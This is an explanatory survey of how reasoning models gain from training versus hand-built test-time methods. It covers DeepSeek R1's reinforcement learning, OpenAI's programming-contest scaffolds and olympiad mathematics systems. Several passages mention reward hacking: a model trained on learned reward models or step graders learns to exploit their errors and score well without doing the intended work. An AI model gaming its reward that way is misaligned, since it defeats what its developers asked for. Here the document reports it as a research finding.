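The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1. Raising it for a good answer increases J only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε, where the clip stops the increase so that a single batch of samples cannot change the model too much. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a correct answer more than 20% likelier in one round does not increase J any further. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets the probability rise elevenfold.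 It found that low values cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while high ones could make training unstable.

The last term, βDᵢ, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model:

Dᵢ = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

Here π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference copy and the model in training assign to the answer. D is zero when the two are equal and grows as they diverge. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

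GRPO's main advantage over its predecessor, PPO, is that it needs less memory and compute. PPO trains a value model, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the paper's Nature version, DeepSeek argues that such predictions are especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. In a test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning.

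The drawback of this simplicity is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a long detour, training reinforces the detour too. But useful steps should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so over millions of samples training can still favor them. A process reward model would score each step directly, and R1-Zero was a test of whether training could work without one.

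### R1-Zero's scores and the stages that led to R1

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The paper's first version gave the final figure as 71.0%. A majority vote over 16 answers per problem raised the score to 86.7%, equivalent to 26 of the exam's 30 problems.

These results isolate the effect of training better than OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o did, because both scores come from the same base model. Some of the early rise may only reflect the model learning to give its answer in the required format, which base models don't do reliably. The figures also don't show how well V3-Base would have scored with a step grader or a tree search.

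Voting, a hand-designed method, still added nine points to the trained model's score, almost exactly what it had added to o1's score on the same exam.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
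2. Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and other material, such as writing tasks. The reasoning examples came from sampling many answers and keeping the good ones.
4. More reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table gives scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors.

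| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 46.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 83.3% |

The extra stages helped most with following instructions and programming. R1 scored about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30. It did worse on the science questions of GPQA, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The first stage lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek blamed on the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss.

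The description "trained only on final answers" therefore fits R1-Zero but not R1, which was also trained on selected examples and with learned reward models. DeepSeek used the models of human preference only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step grading and tree search

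The Nature supplement includes a short account of what had not worked. DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models.

It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Earlier projects avoided this problem by controlling the format of the model's output. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put one step on each line, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to write numbered steps with titles. A chain of thought is harder to divide into steps when the model digresses, rechecks earlier work and starts again.

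It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct. DeepSeek considered human labelling impossible to scale up, and labels produced by models were often not good enough. Researchers can instead label a step by completing the solution from that point many times and checking whether any attempt succeeds, but Jiang and colleagues avoided this because it takes so much computation. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing graders typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. AIME problems fall in this harder range.

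DeepSeek's third reason was reward hacking, which it considered inevitable with a learned step grader. Retraining the grader to keep up would take more computation and complicate the whole process. Reinforcement learning changes the model in response to the grader's scores, unlike using a grader only to pick among finished solutions, and millions of attempts give the model many chances to learn what the grader overrates. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem without reinforcement learning. In an early phase of their labelling, solutions got stuck repeatedly adding reasonable-sounding steps that hardly advanced. A grader that checks only whether each step is correct would score these steps highly.

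DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

For tree search, DeepSeek followed AlphaGo's approach. It prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, used a pretrained value model to guide the search for answers, trained both models on the results, and repeated the cycle. DeepSeek ran into two problems as it scaled this up.

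One problem was the number of possible continuations. The Game of 24 has 1,152 paths and chess has a well-defined set of moves, but text is far less restricted. If only two tokens were plausible at each point, a 1,000-token solution would have 2^1000 versions, a number with 302 digits. DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each partial solution, but then the model could get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues point out that searching over whole steps makes the tree shallower, but that a step can be worded in so many ways that the number of branches remains a problem.

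The other problem was the value model, which guides every stage of the search. AlphaGo succeeded by steadily improving its value model, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that with text. A Go position can be judged from the board alone, but the value of a half-finished chain of thought also depends on whether the model will notice its mistakes later. The same difficulty made PPO's value model hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers when a good value model is already available, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained a major challenge.

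### What one laboratory's failure can show

DeepSeek wrote that its setbacks with step grading and tree search did not mean these methods could not produce good reasoning models. The failures also call for caution because the account takes up only about a page and gives no scores, model sizes or budgets for them. A reader cannot tell whether step grading did slightly or much worse than rewarding final answers, or how much effort went into each.

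DeepSeek's experience with its successful method shows why such details matter. It first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. If DeepSeek had stopped at the smaller models, it might have listed rewards for final answers among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek also reports trying step grading and tree search early in R1's development. The supplement doesn't specify which model sizes it used, but if it used the smaller ones, these methods could have failed because of the models' size.

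DeepSeek showed that neither step grading nor tree search is necessary, because a model trained without them reached roughly o1's score on AIME. Anyone proposing either method now has to show that it adds enough to justify using it. DeepSeek's result leaves open whether the methods help, which only a matched comparison could settle.

### Kimi k1.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a similar method in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), in the same week as DeepSeek's paper. Moonshot also trained its model with reinforcement learning and without tree search, a value model or a process reward model. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, within half a point of R1-Zero. Moonshot argued that a long chain of thought can serve as an implicit search, as *o1 a technical primer* argues for o1.

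Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 first learned from examples of long reasoning, as R1 did. Moonshot also used a learned model to check mathematical answers, whereas DeepSeek used fixed rules for R1-Zero. But in its supplement, DeepSeek also endorses using language models as checkers when they compare a short answer with a known correct one. A step grader usually has to judge whether the reasoning is sound without such a reference.

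Two teams got similar results with different base models, so it is less likely that R1-Zero's success depended on some peculiarity of V3-Base or DeepSeek's software. These results are stronger evidence that the simple recipe is sufficient than that the alternatives fail, because Moonshot and DeepSeek both trained their models without the alternatives.

### Where step grading and tree search did help

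The strongest counterexample, *rStar-Math* (2025), appeared in the same month. Guan and colleagues at Microsoft used the cycle that DeepSeek had found difficult. Monte Carlo tree search produced solutions, a language model and a step grader learned from them, and the improved pair ran the next round of search. After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%.

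That model was no larger than the smallest one on which DeepSeek's recipe had failed. Search and step grading may therefore be most useful for models too weak to learn from final answers alone, though the two projects used different models and tests. The 90.0% score also depended on using the grader and search while answering questions, whereas R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the harder AIME with the model alone.

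Other successes also came from using a grader at test time. Jiang and colleagues reported that tree search with a reward model as the grader significantly improved a small Llama model's results on four sets of math problems. They trained the grader only on whether final answers were right, but found that it could also judge individual steps to some extent. According to Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) got better results when the model revised each sampled solution before a grader chose one than when the grader chose among unrevised samples. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues also cite a study in which more elaborate procedures beat simple selection only when the grader was at least 90% accurate.

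These results fit DeepSeek's view that graders are useful for ranking answers and guiding search. The dispute is over using graders as a reward in training, and researchers returned to it in 2025 and 2026. Some looked for ways to judge steps without a learned grader. *TreeRL* (2025) and *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) both bring trees into reinforcement learning. When several answers share a beginning and then branch, a program can compare the branches' success rates by checking only the final answers. If six of eight answers succeed after one step and only one of eight after another, the step with six successes was probably better. The main drawback is the extra sampling.

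Other papers kept the learned grader but tried to improve it or limit its influence. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training step graders without known answers by spending more computation on verification. One version of the grader writes out a chain of thought before judging each step. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level feedback to GRPO but makes it depend on a verifier because, much as DeepSeek argued, a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

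*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared type, which specifies the step's inputs and outputs. Nobody has to label steps, and the model has no learned grader to exploit. This avoids DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking, but only for reasoning made of operations that people have defined in advance.

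## Programming contests: OpenAI's o1-ioi against o3

In a programming contest, entrants write programs to solve problems, and a grader runs each program on hidden tests. Entrants see only a few example tests in the problem statement. Contests also limit submissions or penalise wrong ones, so a system that can write thousands of programs still has to choose a few to submit. From 2022 to 2024, engineers built elaborate scaffolds to make that choice.

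In 2024, OpenAI built a scaffold by hand for o1-ioi, a version of o1. It later tested o3, a successor with more training, on the same six problems with the same submission limit, but without most of the scaffold. This is the most direct published comparison between a hand-built method and a trained model, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

### AlphaCode's million samples

OpenAI's scaffold followed a pattern set by DeepMind's AlphaCode. As *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains, DeepMind pretrained models of up to 41 billion parameters on code from GitHub and fine-tuned them on people's contest submissions. For each new problem, the system then went through four stages:

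1. **Sampling.** The models wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt made the programs more varied.
2. **Filtering.** The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded the failures, about 99% of the total. Tens of thousands could remain.
3. **Clustering.** A separate model, trained to write test inputs, produced new ones for the problem. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into one cluster, because they were probably versions of the same solution.
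4. **Submission.** The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest cluster is a form of majority voting. It relies on the fact that correct programs must produce the same outputs for the same inputs, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median entrant in ten Codeforces contests, with an estimated rating of 1238. On a separate set of problems, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to a million raised the share solved by the largest model from 16.9% to 31.8%, about five percentage points for every tenfold increase. Clustering raised the share further, to 34.2%.

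*AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that is based on Google's Gemini Pro and uses a second learned model to pick the best program in each cluster. AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants and needed only about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. DeepMind changed the language model, training data and selection method together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them, although DeepMind considered the stronger language model key.

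### The pipeline around o1-ioi

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has several subtasks, such as a version with small inputs that a slow program can handle. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's account of the project, sets out how the scaffold chose its submissions:

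1. **Splitting.** Engineers made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out information about the others. The model wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
2. **Test inputs.** The model also wrote programs that generated random inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The scaffold accepted an input if at least 75% of the validators passed it, and collected 256 of them.
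3. **Clustering.** Programs with identical outputs on all 256 inputs formed a cluster.
4. **Reranking.** Each program's score combined the rating of a learned scoring function with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it.
5. **Submission.** The scaffold took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped work on a subtask once a program had earned full marks.

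The penalty in the fourth stage spreads submissions across different solutions. Suppose one cluster averages 0.80 and another 0.74, and each submission lowers its cluster's score by 0.05. The first two submissions come from the first cluster, which brings its score down to 0.70, so the third comes from the second cluster. OpenAI tuned the actual weights by simulating submissions to problems from earlier olympiads with random settings.

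The scaffold also used solved subtasks to rule out programs for harder ones. If a harder subtask included all the inputs of a solved one, the scaffold dropped any program whose outputs on those inputs differed from the solved subtask's, because it was almost certainly wrong.

The model wrote the candidate solutions, the input generators and the validators, and the engineers decided how to combine them.

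### Ratings and olympiad scores

OpenAI measured the effect of each addition in simulated Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full pipeline | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's Codeforces rating, and the hand-built selection added 407. About 70% of the selection's contribution came from its simplest part, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. o3 scored 510 points above o1 with both additions. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, so a gap of that size means o3 should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

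At the olympiad, o1-ioi competed live. OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems afterwards.

| System | Selection method | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Full pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | None | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | The 50 samples with the most test-time compute | 50 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360 points. With 213, o1-ioi was in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Its score with 10,000 submissions shows that it had written programs good enough for gold, but the pipeline did not select them. Careful selection added 57 points over random choice, while submitting everything would have added roughly 206.

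### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI noticed that o3 often tested its work in a way that resembles part of o1-ioi's pipeline. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility, then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the outputs.

A contest problem might ask for the largest sum of any run of one or more consecutive numbers in a list of up to 200,000. A brute-force program adds up every run and keeps the largest sum. This is easy to get right, but the longest lists contain about 20 billion runs, so the program would exceed the time limit. A fast program reads the list once. It adds each number to a running total, records the highest total so far, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. An easy mistake is to start the record at zero, which gives the wrong answer when every number is negative.

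| List | Brute force | Fast program with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −5, 4, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, −1, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

The faulty program passes the first two lists, which could easily be the example tests in the problem statement. The third reveals the mistake, because the sum of a run of negative numbers can't be zero. Random short lists would soon include a case like this. In the example OpenAI published, o3 ran this kind of test with random strings of up to four letters, and its fast program passed.

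This habit partly reproduces the pipeline's second and third stages, which also generate test inputs and compare programs by their outputs. The pipeline compared thousands of candidates with one another, and none of them was known to be right. o3 compared one candidate with a simple program that was probably right, and it could do so before finishing its answer. If the outputs differed, o3 could try to fix the mistake, while the pipeline could only rank or discard a program.

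If o3 misreads the problem, both programs will probably contain the same misunderstanding and agree, so the check will miss the error. Small inputs also can't show whether the fast program is fast enough. The check doesn't replace the parts of the pipeline that split problems into subtasks and decide the order of submissions.

OpenAI describes the habit as having emerged from reinforcement learning. But human contestants use the same technique, so o3 may have encountered it in its pretraining text. The habit is a plausible but unproven explanation for o3's higher score, because OpenAI doesn't report how many points it added.

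### Did training replace the pipeline?

OpenAI concluded that the techniques o3 had learned eliminated the need for hand-engineered clustering and selection. That is correct for winning gold at this olympiad, since o3 passed the gold threshold without clustering, tuned weights or separate prompts for subtasks. It also wrote fewer than a tenth as many programs as o1-ioi.

The 183-point gap between o3 and o1-ioi doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the pipeline with training, because o3 was a stronger model trained with much more reinforcement learning. The version of o3 that OpenAI used for the olympiad also had more recent training data than the one it used for Codeforces. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because that data ended before the olympiad took place and OpenAI searched it for the test problems and found none.

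OpenAI reports no run in which o3 used o1-ioi's pipeline. The pipeline raised o1-ioi's score, so it might have raised o3's too, but it might have added little if o3's own checks already caught most of the mistakes that clustering would reveal. OpenAI also reports no score for 50 random o3 samples, so it is unknown how much the rule that replaced the pipeline contributed.

That rule was still a scaffold, though a simple one. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most test-time compute to generate, assuming that longer reasoning produced better programs.

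o3 had more help on Codeforces than is apparent from its headline rating. According to the appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 samples per problem, and o3 could submit ten. For seven of the 73 problems that o3 solved, at most 14 of the 1,162 samples were correct. Ten random samples would have included a correct one at most 11% of the time, so o3 probably solved most of these seven because of the ranking. The scoring function was not written by hand, but it is separate from o3's chain of thought.

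### OpenAI's later contests

OpenAI continued to simplify its scaffolds. At the 2025 olympiad it used several general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specifically for the event. Another model and a basic heuristic chose among the programs they wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The system scored 533.29 points, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might beat any scaffold the team could devise.

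A month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) world finals, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its answers with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The entry still combined GPT-5 with an experimental model.

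In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm final run by the Japanese contest site AtCoder. It took longest on problems D and E, and no human finalist solved C or E. The system scored 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* cites OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, who described the system as a model with a small harness for using more test-time compute. OpenAI was therefore still using a scaffold, though a smaller one than before.

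### GenCluster: the old pipeline around an open model

We have no comparison of o3 with and without a full selection pipeline, but there is one for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA built a pipeline called GenCluster and used it with gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

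GenCluster takes its use of subtasks, generated inputs, validators and clustering from o1-ioi's pipeline, but ranks the clusters with a tournament. Each cluster is represented by its program with the longest chain of thought. The model compares that program with programs from ten randomly chosen clusters, judging which of each pair is better, and the submissions come from the clusters with the most wins.

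The researchers generated 5,000 programs per subtask for the 2025 olympiad and compared several ways of choosing 50 per problem. The gold threshold was 438.3.

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest chain from each cluster | 446.75 |

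The full pipeline scored 147 points more than random choice, which took the model from well below the gold-medal threshold to just above it. A hand-built procedure can still greatly help a model trained to reason. AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster did not help here, probably because correct programs were too rare on such hard problems to form the largest clusters.

Choosing the longest chains, much as OpenAI had done for o3, was worse than choosing at random, but within a cluster the longest chain was better than a random one. The rule's value evidently depends on the model and the candidates, so o3's result can't be attributed to the rule without a test.

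These scores come from single runs on six problems. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

### NVIDIA's refinement loop

GenCluster uses the contest's grader mainly to learn when to stop. A human contestant also learns from a partial score and revises the program. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built this into a procedure called GenCorrect, which has five rounds:

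1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem and decides for itself which subtasks to attempt.
2. The scaffold picks ten programs that differ as much as possible and submits them.
3. The grader returns a score for each subtask.
4. The next prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what works, address what doesn't and keep the attempts varied.

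Five rounds of ten submissions use up the olympiad's limit of 50.

The team tested it with two models they had trained further for contests. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for any one token, and Ultra-CC has 550 billion, with 55 billion active. For Nano-CC, they report the score on the 2025 olympiad after each stage.

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one program | 130 |
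| After fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

Most of the gain from training came from imitating 1.2 million chains of thought from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reinforcement learning added only 11 points. Ficek and colleagues suggest this was because the fine-tuned model was already strong and a single pass-or-fail reward gives little guidance on answers of up to 255,000 tokens.

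The last step added 177 points, but refinement doesn't account for the whole gain, because the earlier score came from one program and the later one from 50 submissions. The rise from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the fifth is a better measure, though later rounds also bring more submissions. Submitting 200 unrefined samples per problem would have scored 461. Ultra-CC scored 502 with GenCorrect and 505 with 200 unrefined samples. The loop therefore scored about as well with 50 submissions as plain sampling did with 200.

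On the 2025 ICPC problems, progress stopped after two or three rounds. The ICPC grader reports only whether a program passes every test, which gives the model less information than subtask scores would.

In August 2026, the team ran Ultra-CC during that year's olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. In this unofficial, unsupervised run, it scored 535.4 points, against a gold threshold of 361.12. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms that the human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. Although Ultra-CC had the same time limit as the contestants, it had far more computing power, using up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors.

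The engineers had added features to this run for the competition. The last round generated 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them with generated tests, as GenCluster does. After the contest, five runs of the standard GenCorrect procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, averaging 521.72. The live score falls within that range, so there is no clear evidence that the additions helped.

### General models on the same problems

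By late 2026, the best general-purpose models no longer needed a contest pipeline for these problems. *IOI* (2026), a ranking by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, covers three years of olympiads, including 2026. Each model works inside OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, where it can write programs and run its own tests. It submits one final program per problem and gets no score from the grader while it works.

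| Model | Average score, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.61% |

The two leading models had perfect averages across the years, so each earned the full 600 points on the 2026 problems, compared with 535.4 for NVIDIA's system. Vals AI says these models were trained before the 2026 problems came out. GPT-6 Astra used just under a million tokens per problem. In 2025, GenCluster used about 2.4 billion per problem, some 2,500 times as many, and scored lower.

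This fits Brown's forecast, but it doesn't compare the same model with and without a pipeline. OpenCode is also a scaffold, since it supplies the tools and restarts a model that runs out of room while thinking. But it contains no contest strategy and leaves the model to decide what to test and when to stop.

A pipeline could still raise the scores of weaker models. When Ficek and colleagues tested single programs on the 2025 problems, the best open model, GLM-5.2, earned 66% of the points, or about 396, which is below the gold threshold that Nano-CC passed with GenCorrect. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra already have perfect scores, so measuring what a pipeline adds to them would require harder problems.

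## Olympiad and research mathematics: AlphaProof's formal search against reasoning in plain language

Someone has to read a mathematical proof and judge every step, unless it is written in a formal language that a computer can check. AI systems have succeeded with both kinds of proof at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for formal proofs and, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal level. In 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google wrote proofs in ordinary language and reached gold-medal level.

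AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to learn how to search for proofs, so the systems of both years relied on training. But AlphaProof could search in only one formal language, while the later systems were general-purpose models.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language. A Lean user states a theorem and then gives commands that simplify what is left to prove, and Lean checks each command. Suppose the theorem is that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A command for proof by induction replaces this goal with two others, which are to prove that the formula holds for the first value of n and that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

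Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how AlphaProof found such proofs. DeepMind combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that had mastered chess, shogi and Go. The system searched over possible commands, and whenever Lean accepted a completed proof, training reinforced the language model's choices. The improved model could then attempt harder problems. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

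DeepSeek could not get a similar cycle to work on ordinary text, partly because half-finished solutions were hard to judge. Lean makes that easier because it lists exactly which goals remain to be proved. Lean also rejects faulty arguments, so a model can't earn a reward for one that merely sounds right.

The drawback is that people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, and AlphaProof's general training set held 80 million formal problems. Even an inaccurate translation could be useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

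The olympiad translations had to be exact, so people wrote them by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The first problem of 2024 asked for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. With α = 2 the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. With α = 1 it is n(n + 1)/2, which fails when n is 2. The answer is the even integers. For such problems, AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove them.

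AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this test-time reinforcement learning, because the training set shrinks from 80 million general problems to a single target and its variants. AlphaProof therefore used some of its test-time compute to update the model's weights, which neither Tree of Thoughts nor a long chain of thought does.

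A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry by pairing a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that deduces consequences from a diagram by fixed rules. On the fourth problem, it proposed adding a point E that forms a right angle with two existing points. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the proof needed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. It had already solved 83% of olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

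Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while the DeepMind systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, so their score is not directly comparable with a student's.

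### The 2025 olympiad

In 2025, OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' conditions. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and greater test-time compute rather than a method designed for the task.

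Google's Gemini Deep Think also solved five problems in ordinary language within the contest time. It explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Google also gave it extra thinking time, past solutions and hints. Gemini needed neither a translator nor days of computation, but engineers still chose part of its prompt. The two set-ups are hard to compare because Wei's announcement omits how many attempts OpenAI's model made at each problem and how OpenAI chose among them.

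OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Wei and Sheryl Hsu, another member of the team, described this to Scientific American as a major step towards solving the problem of models making things up. Declining to answer was simple for AlphaProof, because a failed search leaves no proof to submit. A model writing in plain language can always produce something that looks like a proof, so it has to detect its own failures.

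The move from silver to gold does not by itself show that plain-language reasoning is better than formal search, because the two years had different problems and models improved quickly between them. OpenAI's Noam Brown recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was still a standard test for new models in 2024. DeepMind had also tried a plain-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising, but gave no score.

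Formal search also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several successors to AlphaProof, including Harmonic's Aristotle. Aristotle also reached gold level on the 2025 problems, by combining Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning. On the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem contest for undergraduates, two other formal systems solved every problem, and a third, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11. Seed-Prover's developers had trained the model itself to call tools. Plain-language models therefore did not clearly outperform formal search, but they made it unnecessary for a gold-level score and removed the need for people to translate the problems into formal language.

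### Huang and Yang's loop around Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI and Google used models that the public could not yet try. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested how far models that were already available could get with a scaffold. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A separate prompt then asks it to check the solution and report any errors, which it corrects. Checking and correcting repeat until the program accepts the solution or gives up. The model never uses Lean and receives no extra training.

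With any of three models, the loop solved five of the six problems from 2025.

| Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |

For Gemini, the loop raised the score by 54 percentage points, from about 13 points out of 42 to 36. The comparison is fairer than most in this field because it tests the same model with and without the loop. The scores without the loop already included another method of improving answers with extra test-time compute, so a single unaided attempt would probably have scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so they could not have seen the problems in training, but GPT-5 came out afterwards, which makes its result less certain.

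All three models were trained to reason and could check their work within a chain of thought, yet a separate check still helped. A model may find mistakes more easily when told to look for errors in a finished solution than when it is still trying to make its own idea work. Part of the gain may also come from using more computation on each problem.

Huang and Yang conclude that strong models already have the mathematical ability and that a loop like theirs is essential for turning it into rigorous proofs. The loop may be essential for these three models on these problems, but that is harder to defend as a general rule, since Wei credited OpenAI's gold to general-purpose training and compute. The scores establish that the loop is useful, but not whether it only brings out ability the models already have.

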